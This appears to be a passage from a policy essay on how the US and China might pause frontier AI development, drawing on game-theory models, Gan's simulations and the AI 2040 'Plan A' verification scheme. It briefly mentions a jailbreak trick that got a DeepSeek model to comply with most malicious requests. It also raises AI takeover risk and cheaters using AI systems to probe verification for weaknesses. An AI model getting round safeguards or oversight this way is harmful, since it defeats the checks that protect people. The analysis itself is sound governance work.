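States sometimes fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a settlement would have. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon explained that a settlement can fail because of a *commitment problem*, in which a side that is growing stronger can't bind itself not to use its strength later. Robert Powell developed the idea in 2006 and showed that the problem depends on the size and speed of the shift in power.

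Suppose two countries compete for something worth 100, and each would lose 10 in a contest, whoever won. Today the leader would win 70 per cent of the time, so it expects 60 from a contest and the follower expects 20. A settlement that gave the leader 65 and the follower 35 would leave both better off than a contest.

If the leader pauses and its chance of winning falls to 40 per cent, the follower can expect 50 from a contest and will no longer accept 35. The leader can foresee that it will get at most 50 if it pauses. It can get 60 by competing now, so it competes.

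The settlement fails because the shift in power (30 points) is larger than the two sides' combined losses from a contest (20 points). If the pause had reduced the leader's chance only to 55 per cent, the follower would have settled for 35, and the leader would have had no reason to refuse.

With AI, the alternative to a bargain is to keep racing, and the dangers of racing include a possible catastrophe. The more dangerous both governments think racing is, the larger the shift in power that a bargain between them can survive. A short pause with a review date also shifts power less than an open-ended one.

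The same reasoning applies to a leader that widens its lead first and promises restraint afterwards. In that case the follower grows weaker and has to trust a much stronger rival to keep its word. Arbel and Tokson, like Toby Ord, warn that a follower might strike first if its defences were about to become useless. Anthropic treats an overwhelming American advantage as a deterrent to aggression. It would deter China once China had fallen behind, but just before that point China might see its last chance to act.

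### The case for widening the lead first

In a passage quoted by Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI policy organisation GovAI, Amodei writes that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible" to give themselves breathing room.

Anthropic made a fuller case in May 2026, four months before Amodei called for pacing. It thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped chip smuggling, closed foreign data centres to Chinese laboratories and blocked distillation. It does not show how it arrived at this range.

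The paper gives the usual argument that a close race makes companies and governments less careful. It also claims that talks with Chinese experts are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead.

Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of the previous year. In a US government test, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

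These figures are a reason to worry about Chinese models, but they don't show that a larger American lead would make those models safer. A lab that is further behind might spend even less on safety.

The timing is also awkward, because Anthropic expects transformative AI to have arrived by 2028, the same year the lead reaches 12 to 24 months in its favourable scenario. A government that followed this plan would race until the most dangerous period began so that it could slow down then.

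### How much time can policy add?

Gan tests three ways to lengthen the time a leader can pause. The table gives the results for the case where all danger ends when the first country finishes. Each country's *research capacity* is what its compute contributes to research after diminishing returns.

| Change to the follower | Catch-up time | Longest pause that keeps the lead | Global risk with a 12-month pause | Global risk with the longest pause |
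|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months | 12.0 months | 29% | 29% |
| Growth of research capacity halved | 13.3 months | 13.4 months | 28% | 24% |
| Speed of own research cut by a quarter | 13.5 months | 13.5 months | 28% | 24% |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 months | 15.2 months | 25% | 18% |

Halving diffusion adds 2.9 months to the follower's catch-up time, while halving the growth of its research capacity adds only 1.3 months. Restrictions on growth work slowly because the follower starts the pause with all the chips it already has. Its capacity would normally double over a year, and at half the growth rate it still rises by 41 per cent.

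Most of the reduction in risk comes from using the extra time. If the leader halves diffusion but still pauses for only 12 months, the risk falls by about four points. It falls by another seven if the leader extends the pause to 15.2 months.

Gan also derives a rule for small changes. Cutting the follower's own research by 10 per cent adds 10 per cent of the calendar lag to the catch-up time. Cutting diffusion by 10 per cent adds 10 per cent of the difference between the catch-up time and the lag. With a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12, each cut adds about 0.6 months. If the true catch-up time were 9.5 months, cutting research would still add 0.6 months, but cutting diffusion would add only about 0.35. The better tool is therefore chip controls if the follower does much of its own research, and security if it mostly copies.

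The figure of 2.9 months assumes that diffusion halves at the start of the period, with the follower still six months behind. If diffusion halved earlier, while the leader was still moving at full speed, the gap would grow. By Gan's simpler equations, in which speeds are constant, the lag would rise from six months towards 12 and the catch-up time would rise towards 24. The gap would grow halfway to its new level in about ten months. Anthropic's hope for a lead of 12 to 24 months may therefore be achievable, but the leader would have to keep moving at full speed to get it, and the follower would have to fail to replace what it could no longer copy.

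A lasting cut in the follower's own research would be much harder to see. If that research halved, the lag would settle at only 6.8 months, while the catch-up time would rise to about 17 months. Politicians who judged chip controls by the published lag could conclude that the controls had failed, even though they had added five months to a possible pause.

### Chips and rented compute in 2026

China makes few advanced chips. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent as much in 2027. Chinese companies make up part of the shortfall by smuggling in chips. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China.

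Renting chips has been easier because, as of May 2026, American export law covered their sale but not their use over the internet. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models on restricted American chips in South-East Asia. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January to close the gap in the law, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May. The US government has since tightened the rules on renting.

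At the start of a pause, the United States could press a data centre in Malaysia, for example, to immediately cut off a Chinese customer renting its chips. This would slow China's research right away, instead of only limiting how quickly it speeds up. Chips smuggled into China would keep working regardless of US action.

Rented compute could also be useful in a bargain because access to it can be withdrawn. If the United States sold China chips in return for restraint, it would permanently strengthen China and get only a promise in return. It could instead rent China access and end it if China broke the deal, which would avoid much of the commitment problem. But China might refuse to depend on a supply that the United States could cut off, especially since it has already turned away Nvidia's H200 chips.

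### Will any lead feel large enough?

On a trip to Washington, Qian heard several people say that the United States should widen its lead so that it would feel comfortable slowing down. She asked how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She concludes that the obstacle is mainly psychological. Chinese models have trailed on every general measure for over a year, yet people keep finding other reasons to fear that China is about to win.

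One of these reasons is talent. Prominent researchers have returned to China from the United States, including the chief executive of Moonshot. But 87 of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025, and Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones.

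Another is electricity. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry consumes almost two-thirds of it, and training models also requires chips. Qian accepts that cheap power helps China run less efficient chips, but she doesn't think it could make up for a shortage of advanced ones during a slowdown.

Most of the data that China's government collects is of little use for frontier models, although people also credit China with an advantage because it collects so much. Chinese text makes up about 1.1 per cent of the web, and Chinese platforms such as WeChat keep their content from other companies, including Chinese ones. Frontier progress increasingly depends on specialised data for the later stages of training, and the Chinese industry that supplies it is still young.

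Her evidence is strongest for the next year or two. Arbel and Tokson expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to limit AI eventually, and think China may have an advantage in some of these. Their view is compatible with hers, because electricity supply matters more once a country has enough chips to use it. A government planning a ten-year pause therefore has to consider China's electricity supply, which would matter little in a one-year pause.

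Anthropic gave a number, 12 to 24 months, so Qian's complaint doesn't apply to everyone. But in the scenario it hopes for, the lead is also still growing, and it doesn't say when the United States should start using that lead to pause. A government could guard against endless postponement by deciding in advance how long a pause it wants. If it wanted a six-month pause and a three-month margin, it would need a catch-up time of nine months. The United States already has that if the AI Futures Project's estimate of about a year is correct.

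### How the plan looks from Beijing

China's public response to Amodei's proposal concentrated on this part of it. *Global Times*, quoted by Alberto, complained of "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Alberto also attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi Jinping, but a second-hand attribution is weak evidence of what Xi thinks. *Global Times* is combative and its editorials are not official policy, but its reading is plausible, because Amodei does want to slow China's progress and presents this as a condition for American restraint.

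American advances can alarm Chinese experts even without new controls. After Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected partners, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. A government that shares this view might want talks, or might spend much more on AI.

Arbel and Tokson describe the second response as a *security dilemma*, in which each country sees the other's defensive measures as threats and reacts to them. They think talk of a race can start one, because each side takes the other's new investments as proof that the danger is real. Anthropic responds to a related worry, that controls will push China into building its own chip industry. It points out that Beijing started its main chip programmes years before the controls and still can't make enough advanced chips.

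That addresses the worry about chips better than the worry about hostility. The measures that widen a lead also differ in how threatening they are. A company that protects its model weights from theft takes nothing China had a right to, whereas Washington is trying to hold back a whole industry when it stops other countries from selling China chipmaking machines. In Gan's model, halving diffusion also adds the most time, so the less provocative approach may also be the more effective one.

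### When would each country choose to pause?

Researchers have built several game-theory models of when a government would pause out of self-interest. In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a front-runner and a laggard that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. They set the value of winning safely at 1 and measure everything else against it. In their model, if the winner has raced, there is a 15 per cent chance of a disaster that harms both countries.

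Racing also adds 0.15 to a country's score, so a laggard that is 0.15 behind draws level if it races while the front-runner pauses. The country with the higher score usually wins, but luck also matters.

The table applies the paper's formulas to a winner-take-all race in which luck matters little. It shows how bad a disaster would have to be, compared with the benefit of a safe win, for the countries to stop racing.

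| Front-runner's advantage | A mutual pause can be stable if a disaster is at least this bad | A mutual pause is the only stable outcome above this level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

A larger lead has two opposite effects. It makes the laggard harder to persuade, because a country that expects to lose gives up less by gambling, so the level in the middle column rises. But a front-runner with a large lead will pause even if the laggard doesn't, because it is likely to win anyway. The laggard then knows the front-runner will stop, so the level in the last column falls.

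Suppose both governments think a disaster would be five times as bad as winning would be good. If they are level, they could both pause or both race, depending on how much they trust each other. If one has an advantage of 0.2, both pause. Now suppose they think a disaster would be only twice as bad as winning would be good. Level countries could agree to pause, but if one had an advantage of 0.2, it would pause alone while the other raced. Opponents of an American pause fear this outcome, which the paper calls *subversion*.

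Roussel and colleagues write that if neither country fears a disaster enough, certainty makes the laggard desperate and the front-runner confident. In their equations one country always wins, so uncertainty means how much luck decides the race, although the paper describes it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. With twice as much luck, a laggard with a disadvantage of 0.2 would join a pause if a disaster were at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, instead of 3.6 times.

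A smaller prize also makes restraint easier. If the loser kept 30 per cent of the value of winning, the level would fall from 3.6 to 2.2, so the argument about finish lines matters for policy. If Arbel and Tokson could persuade both governments that a lead is temporary, a pause would be easier to agree on, even with the same technology.

All of these levels are low compared with human extinction. A government that believed there was a 15 per cent chance of extinction would probably pause whatever the size of the lead, so governments' beliefs about the danger may matter more than who is ahead. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is growing, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes. Most of this evidence comes from Western countries and from before 2026.

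### RAND's game of accelerating or holding back

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models a race between two identical countries, so neither has a lead. Each country develops artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can replace people in most economic and military work. It can do so at a normal pace or accelerate by spending less on reducing risk. The first to succeed gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is less than one half.

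If the rival holds back, accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. When the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. When c is larger, the game is a *coordination game*, in which both can safely hold back if each expects the other to.

If coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 40 and x is 0.3, the gain is 12. A shared loss of 10 would not stop the race, but a loss of 15 could. If coming second were worth 70, the gain would be only 6, and a loss of 10 would be enough to stop the race.

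In this game, a country never benefits from holding back alone. Once its rival has accelerated, both countries face the full danger, so staying cautious only reduces its chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues get a different answer because in their model the danger depends on who wins, and a cautious front-runner prevents the disaster if it wins. The truth is probably in between, since a second reckless programme adds to the danger created by the first. Abraham and colleagues mention this as a possible extension.

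In another version of the game, the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. Restraint then depends partly on what each country gains in the meantime. Suppose acceleration offers a net gain of 6 in the final contest. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, a country will hold back as long as restraint gives it at least 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, restraint has to give it at least 6 more per round.

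As AGI gets closer, the final prize matters more relative to the everyday benefits of restraint. This is a problem for any plan to widen the lead first and negotiate later. The leader might be in a stronger position by then, but both countries would also be more tempted to race.

### Could the follower pause first?

A blog post called *pause from behind losing heroically* argues that the laggard should sometimes be the first to stop. If it is certain to lose, it can only choose whether it loses to a rival that is rushing or to one that has time to be careful. By stopping, it takes pressure off the leader and improves its own chance of survival.

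The argument requires four things to be true of the laggard:

- It can't catch up while both countries continue at their present speeds.
- The leader won't slow down enough by itself for the laggard to overtake.
- The laggard would rather lose to the leader than have AI take over.
- The winner gains control of the world, so coming second brings no reward worth racing for.

If the laggard pauses, the leader should pause too, provided it can tell when the laggard resumes, the laggard still couldn't catch up after both resumed, and no new method is likely to change who is ahead in the meantime. The leader doesn't have to trust the laggard to stay paused, because it can restart whenever the laggard does.

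China doesn't meet these conditions today. It is only months behind, and a good second-best AI would help its economy and army. Chinese leaders might also doubt that an American victory would be any better for them than an AI takeover. The author has since abandoned most of the argument, because progress may be too uneven for the leading country to pause in time, and a short pause may not be enough to solve alignment.

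Stopping first is also unattractive if the rival takes a long time to notice. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two equal companies. Each wants both to stop but doesn't want to go first. If each would be slow to learn that the other had stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. The paper suggests that the model may also apply to countries. However, the model assumes that stopping is permanent, and a country that could restart would risk less by going first.

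### Is a follower readier to agree while it is behind?

In Roussel and colleagues' equations, a country's incentive to race can first rise and then fall as it drops further behind. This is more complicated than Anthropic's assumption that China will be easier to deal with if it is far behind. Suppose the front-runner has paused and both countries think a disaster would be twice as bad as winning would be good. If the other country is level with the front-runner, it prefers to pause too. At a disadvantage of 0.1, it does better by racing, and the gain is worth 7 per cent of the value of winning. The gain rises to 9 per cent at a disadvantage of 0.2, then falls to 5 per cent at 0.3 and 1 per cent at 0.5.

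The hardest country to persuade is therefore one that is clearly behind but could still win by taking risks. A country much further behind has so little chance of winning that a modest offer, such as a share of the economic benefits, could outweigh what it gives up by pausing. Widening a lead could therefore make agreement harder at first and easier later. Nobody knows where a six-month lag would fall on this scale.

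A weaker position can also increase the temptation to cheat. Gan considers a mutual pause during which a country might secretly resume work, and varies the share of control each country expects if the agreement collapses into an open race. The agreement can last almost 19 months when the shares are equal, but less than 11 months when the leader's share is 55 per cent and less than three months when it is 60 per cent. It is shorter because a follower with a smaller share loses less if the leader catches it cheating and gains more if it succeeds.

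The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle whether a larger lead makes restraint easier. China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI while it was behind, but that required almost no concessions, and a pause would require much more. If both countries froze their models where they were, China would be accepting second place, and the United States would keep the nine-to-one advantage in compute that Parrack describes. China would probably want something in return, such as a limit on American data centres or better access to chips, and either would reduce the lead that had made the United States willing to pause.

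China's willingness to agree may also depend less on the current size of the gap than on whether it expects the gap to grow or shrink. If its leaders expect to close the chip gap within ten years, they have a reason to wait for better terms. But if they believe the forecast that Huawei's output will fall from 4 to 2 per cent of Nvidia's, they would do better to negotiate before their position gets worse.

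## Would a mutual pause solve the problem?

If the United States and China pause together, the gap between them stays the same. The leader can then stay paused for as long as the agreement holds, instead of having to restart before the follower catches up.

In Gan's simulation, nearly all the benefit of a mutual pause comes from the fact that it can last longer than a pause by the leader alone. If both countries pause for 12 months, the global risk of catastrophe is 27 per cent, only slightly below the 29 per cent when the leader pauses alone. The risk falls to 7 per cent if both pause for 24 months, and to 2.3 per cent if both pause for 36.

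These figures assume that both countries keep their word, but each would be tempted to secretly resume capability work (a *breakout*). The *response window* is the time the other country then has to detect the breakout and restart its own programme before it is too late.

### Gan's agreement game

Gan asks when two self-interested governments would sign such an agreement and keep to it. At a review date, each government chooses whether to pause or advance, and its payoff depends on what both do:

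| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and its rival doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race openly | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

To get these numbers, Gan assumes that each country values its survival at 1 and full control over the future at 4, and expects half of that control unless one side wins outright. Gan sets the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

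Without monitoring, the choice to pause is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by advancing, whether its rival pauses (3.2 against 2.5) or advances (1.0 against 0.6). Both therefore advance and get 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

With monitoring, a country may discover a breakout in time to restart its own AI development. Its threat to restart is believable because restarting gives it a payoff of 1.0, compared with 0.6 for waiting. If it restarts, the country that cheated gets 1.0 instead of 3.2.

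### Strong enough to deter, cheap enough to accept

Let *m* be the intensity of monitoring, measured as the average rate per month at which inspectors would discover a breakout, and let *w* be the response window in months. The chance that a breakout stays hidden for the whole window is e^(−mw), so a country that cheats can expect:

3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw))

The country keeps the agreement if this is no more than 2.5. Rearranging gives the first condition:

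m × w ≥ ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 0.383

If the window halves, the countries need twice as much monitoring.

The second condition limits how much monitoring each country will accept. A country gains 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, but monitoring reduces its payoff by 27 for every unit of *m*. It accepts monitoring only if 27*m* is at most 1.5, so *m* can't exceed about 0.056.

Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or about 6.9 months. At the start of the pause, the window equals the follower's catch-up time of 12 months, so the countries need an *m* of only 0.032. This reduces each country's payoff by 0.86 to 1.64, still well above the 1.0 it would get from racing.

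This amount of monitoring would catch only 32 per cent of breakouts in time. That is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but a government might not accept a 68 per cent chance that a rival's attempted breakout would succeed. Catching 90 per cent would cost each country more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

### The shrinking window

During the pause, both countries' models stay the same, but each country's compute keeps doubling every six months. A follower that breaks the pause in the second year therefore has more chips than it would have had in the first, and needs less time to reach the level at which the leader paused.

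| Months into the pause | Response window | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9. Monitoring could still deter a breakout after that, but it would cost so much that both countries would rather race.

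Anyone who watched only the capability gap would miss this, because the gap never changes. Inspection standards would also have to tighten over time. A system that always detected a breakout within ten months would be good enough at the start, but a year later the follower would need only 8.6 months to catch up.

### What moves the date

Gan varies the example in several ways:

| Change to the example | Last month at which the agreement pays |
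|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never pays |
| The leader needs two months to restart after detecting a breakout | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader's breakouts also get faster as compute grows | 12.4 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never pays |

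If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement is worthwhile for almost all of a planned 36-month pause. After month 31.8, too little time remains before the scheduled restart for a breakout to succeed.

Shared safety research makes cooperation more valuable. Gan assumes that the follower does as much safety research as the leader while both countries comply. In the simulation, this cuts the risk under a 36-month mutual pause by about a third. Applying the same cut to the game raises the value of a mutual pause from 2.5 to 2.6 and shortens the window the countries need to 5.4 months. Inspectors already visiting data centres might be able to check the safety work with little extra effort.

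The date also depends heavily on how much the follower relies on the leader. The main example assumes a very weak follower, which makes a catch-up time of 12 months possible. Under Gan's equations, an agreement stops being worthwhile after about nine months if the US has the 16-fold compute advantage that the Institute for Progress estimates, and after about two months if the advantage is fivefold.

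When two countries have equal capabilities, whichever one cheats moves ahead immediately, so an agreement depends on how large a lead would be decisive. If six months' progress were enough to win, the agreement would never be worthwhile at Gan's baseline monitoring cost. If winning took 12 months' progress, the agreement would be worthwhile until month 12.4. Lower monitoring costs matter most in such cases. At half the baseline cost, the window needs to be only about 3.4 months, so an agreement could begin even with a follower that had as much compute as the leader and was six months behind.

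### How much depends on the assumptions?

The 18.9-month figure depends on payoffs that Gan chose, so it is not a forecast. Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. A government that cared more about control would find a breakout more tempting.

Racing also remains an equilibrium, even when monitoring is affordable, because neither government can do better by pausing if it expects the other to race. The game shows that two governments could sustain a pause, but not that they would choose one.

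The game's risks are also much lower than those in Gan's simulation, where a full-speed race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. At that level of danger, a leader that caught the follower breaking the pause would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart would not be believable and the follower could cheat without being punished. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes believable after about six months. In that case, the agreement is worthwhile only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

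A mutual pause can fail if racing is so dangerous that threatening it as punishment isn't believable. It can also fail when the risk is lower. If a race has a 28 per cent chance of catastrophe, cooperation prevents too little harm to justify the monitoring, and the agreement stops being worthwhile almost immediately.

Gan also assumes that a follower wins once it passes the frozen frontier, which may make the agreement look more fragile than it is. In the simulation, a leader that restarts after three years still reaches the final milestone first. If only that milestone mattered, the follower would gain little by breaking the agreement.

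How much the risk falls also depends on what happens after the pause. A 24-month mutual pause leaves a 7 per cent chance of catastrophe if all danger ends when the first country finishes its programme. The chance is 79 per cent if the second country remains dangerous, because it still has to finish its own programme with less safety knowledge.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for restraint by both countries is *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In it, American and Chinese leaders act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The forecasters call it Plan A because it describes what they think should happen, not what they expect.

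In the scenario, the two countries agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. For the next few years their companies keep developing AI under a shared capability ceiling, which both governments raise at the same rate. Both countries pause development in 2035, when AI reaches the level of the best human experts, and restart it in 2040.

Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, argues in Astral Codex Ten that China might agree because its leaders have similar fears about AI and because they are losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit them.

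Plan A would stop China from overtaking a paused America by having both countries move at the same pace, but the United States would give up most of its lead. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, said in a podcast interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that companies should publish nearly everything about how they train their models, and that other companies and countries should be allowed to catch up. The result would be close to a tie, whereas the gap in Gan's game is fixed.

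A mutual pause could help China catch up if the agreement later collapsed. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by the research organisation Forethought, which broadly supports the plan, gives the United States 80 per cent of compute before the deal and an expected 35 per cent in 2040. China's share rises from 8 to 20 per cent, and everyone else's from 12 to 45 per cent. China would also have learned the best American methods, so it would have a much better chance of winning a new race.

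Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms that would attract Beijing are also the ones most likely to put off Washington. If a deal preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment.

Plan A puts the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 per cent. Even if it did happen, Kokotajlo thinks there would be a roughly 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe. He now believes that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, so a mutual slowdown might begin with a unilateral one.

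### What would inspectors have to check?

To verify Plan A, the two countries would have to:

1. **Control new chips.** Only a few companies design or make advanced AI chips. Auditors at the factories would check that every chip went to a licensed customer.
2. **Find existing chips.** Most are in huge data centres that are hard to hide. Governments would trace the rest through sales records.
3. **Move the chips to audited sites.** Each country could send inspectors to the other's data centres.
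4. **Monitor what the chips do.** Large training runs could take place only in audited clusters. Inspectors would have to tell training apart from serving customers, whose conversations would stay private.
5. **Follow the research.** Companies would publish new methods, and an international body would decide which were too dangerous to use.

Alexander says the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the first installations would cost less than $10 billion, and the equipment would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre.

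The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. According to Alexander, it calculates that a country would need more than a decade to produce runaway AI progress with the remaining 1.5 per cent. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the team acknowledges that its members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain.

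Kokotajlo argues that a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. This is reassuring while the open projects are advancing, but less so between 2035 and 2040, when they would be paused and even a slow secret project could catch up.

Other proposals would require inspectors to check more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict dangerous research as well as the scale of training. Inspectors can count chips but would find it much harder to detect a few researchers working out a better algorithm on paper. Plan A partly avoids this difficulty because it lets companies study new methods openly but restricts their use.

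### Inspection exposes secrets

At the start of Gan's example, monitoring takes up more than half of what each country gains from cooperating. If the cost estimates for Plan A are even roughly right, the real expense of monitoring would be a much smaller share of what governments and companies spend on AI. That expense probably wouldn't prevent a deal, though secrecy might.

Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources, not this security risk.

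The problem could be severe for AI, because the same data centre may serve businesses, soldiers and spies. An inspector with enough access to confirm that nobody was training a forbidden model might also learn how to build better models or sabotage the site. If these risks made monitoring seem twice as costly to a government, the agreement in Gan's example would never begin.

Plan A proposes publishing the research, which would leave inspectors with less to steal but give up the leader's advantage. Engineers could instead build devices that report only whether a data centre has broken a rule, but each government would have to trust equipment that its rival was trying to defeat. Forethought warns that a cheater could use millions of expert-level AIs to search the verification system for weaknesses.

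### When a breakout takes days

Gan's response window shrinks over months, but in Plan A it could shrink to days. In that scenario, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. Forethought compares the growing stock of chips to dry tinder. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make a runaway burst of AI progress about five times as fast. A burst that would last a year in 2030 would last about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

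Most of that growth comes before the pause. From 2034 to 2040, compute multiplies by roughly 1.3 to 2 each year under the plan, compared with four in Gan's example. At the middle of that range, compute would grow about tenfold during the five-year pause, slightly more than the roughly ninefold growth at which Gan's agreement stops being worthwhile. By this measure, slower chip growth could extend Gan's 19 months to nearly five years, although Plan A would begin its pause with the two countries closer together and with breakouts already much faster.

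To deter cheating, Plan A relies on *mutually assured compute destruction*. The United States would put its new data centres in a place such as Mongolia, within China's reach, and the chips in them would stop working without regular encrypted messages from China. China would put its new data centres in Canada under similar terms. If either country broke the agreement, the other could destroy the new data centres and return both to roughly the compute they had before the deal.

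Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation. The same fear would discourage a country from destroying a cheat's data centres, since it would expect to lose its own. It might also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy. Gan's high-risk case has a similar problem, since the victim of a breakout prefers to do nothing. Forethought suggests that governments could let highly reliable AI systems carry out the attack without human approval, but many people want humans to keep that kind of decision.

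Forethought prefers to begin by halting the construction of data centres and chip factories, and to raise capabilities slowly through better software. With fewer new chips, the speed at which a country could advance by breaking the pause would grow much less while the pause lasted. However, software leaks more easily to secret projects, and larger models with readable reasoning are probably safer than small models with hidden reasoning. Forethought is unsure which approach is better overall, but points out that governments could easily add chips later and would be very reluctant to destroy them.

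### Countries outside the agreement

Gan's game has only two players, but a long pause would give other countries time to catch up with the leader, even if they were too far behind to matter when the pause began.

By Gan's equations, a country two years behind with a hundredth of the leader's compute would catch up in about three years without copying anything, if its compute also doubled every six months. It would catch up sooner if it could copy published research. A pause could therefore leave such a country out if it lasted one year, but not if it lasted five.

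Alexander thinks other countries could join Plan A as near-powerless observers, in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth it produces. He calls this a nice gesture rather than a necessity, because no other country can do much with AI by itself. That may be true in 2029, but it is doubtful for 2040, when 45 per cent of compute is projected to be outside the United States and China. Rodriguez and Cox are more cautious, writing in their summary that the agreement should eventually include every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain.

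Control over chips would help, because a country can't easily build a frontier AI programme if a few licensed factories refuse to supply it. This protection would weaken over decades as better chips and algorithms let people train dangerous AI on ordinary research computers. This is partly why Alexander wants the two countries to finish their safety work within a decade or two.

More participants would also make a breakout harder to punish. In Forethought's example, Europe catches up and places some data centres within America's reach and others within China's. The United States would then depend on China to punish a European breakout, and China and Europe could break out together.

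### US-China talks after the September summit

The United States and China have not agreed to anything close to a pause. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi Jinping's visit to Washington ended the next day with an agreement to continue the dialogue and open a channel for reporting AI incidents.

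*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical except for the subject. The White House announced a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, while Beijing called it a dialogue on AI. The difference is mostly vocabulary, so the American wording doesn't mean that the two countries are negotiating over superintelligence in Plan A's sense.

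In November Bessent said that the work had begun. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that, before leaving for Trump's third meeting of the year with Xi, he said the two sides would take the dialogue further in Shenzhen and warned against illusions about their differences. The aims he listed did not include inspections or any limit on development.

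Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the channel to cover events such as an AI agent breaking into foreign computers or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first need to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share with each other. They would probably also need dedicated technical staff.

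A country attempting a breakout would not report itself, so the channel can't serve as the monitoring in Gan's game. It could still help inspectors later, because a government must know what its own companies are doing before it can prove to others that they have stopped. Exchanging test methods might also lead to the shared safety research that makes Gan's agreement last longer.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the U.S.-China relationship allows. He believes China is near enough to the United States to think it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation on AI. He still sees the talks as a way to build confidence. Confidence could matter even before there is anything to verify, because in Gan's game two governments that expect each other to race will race, even when a monitored pause would leave both better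 off.

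## Did earlier moratoria let rivals catch up?

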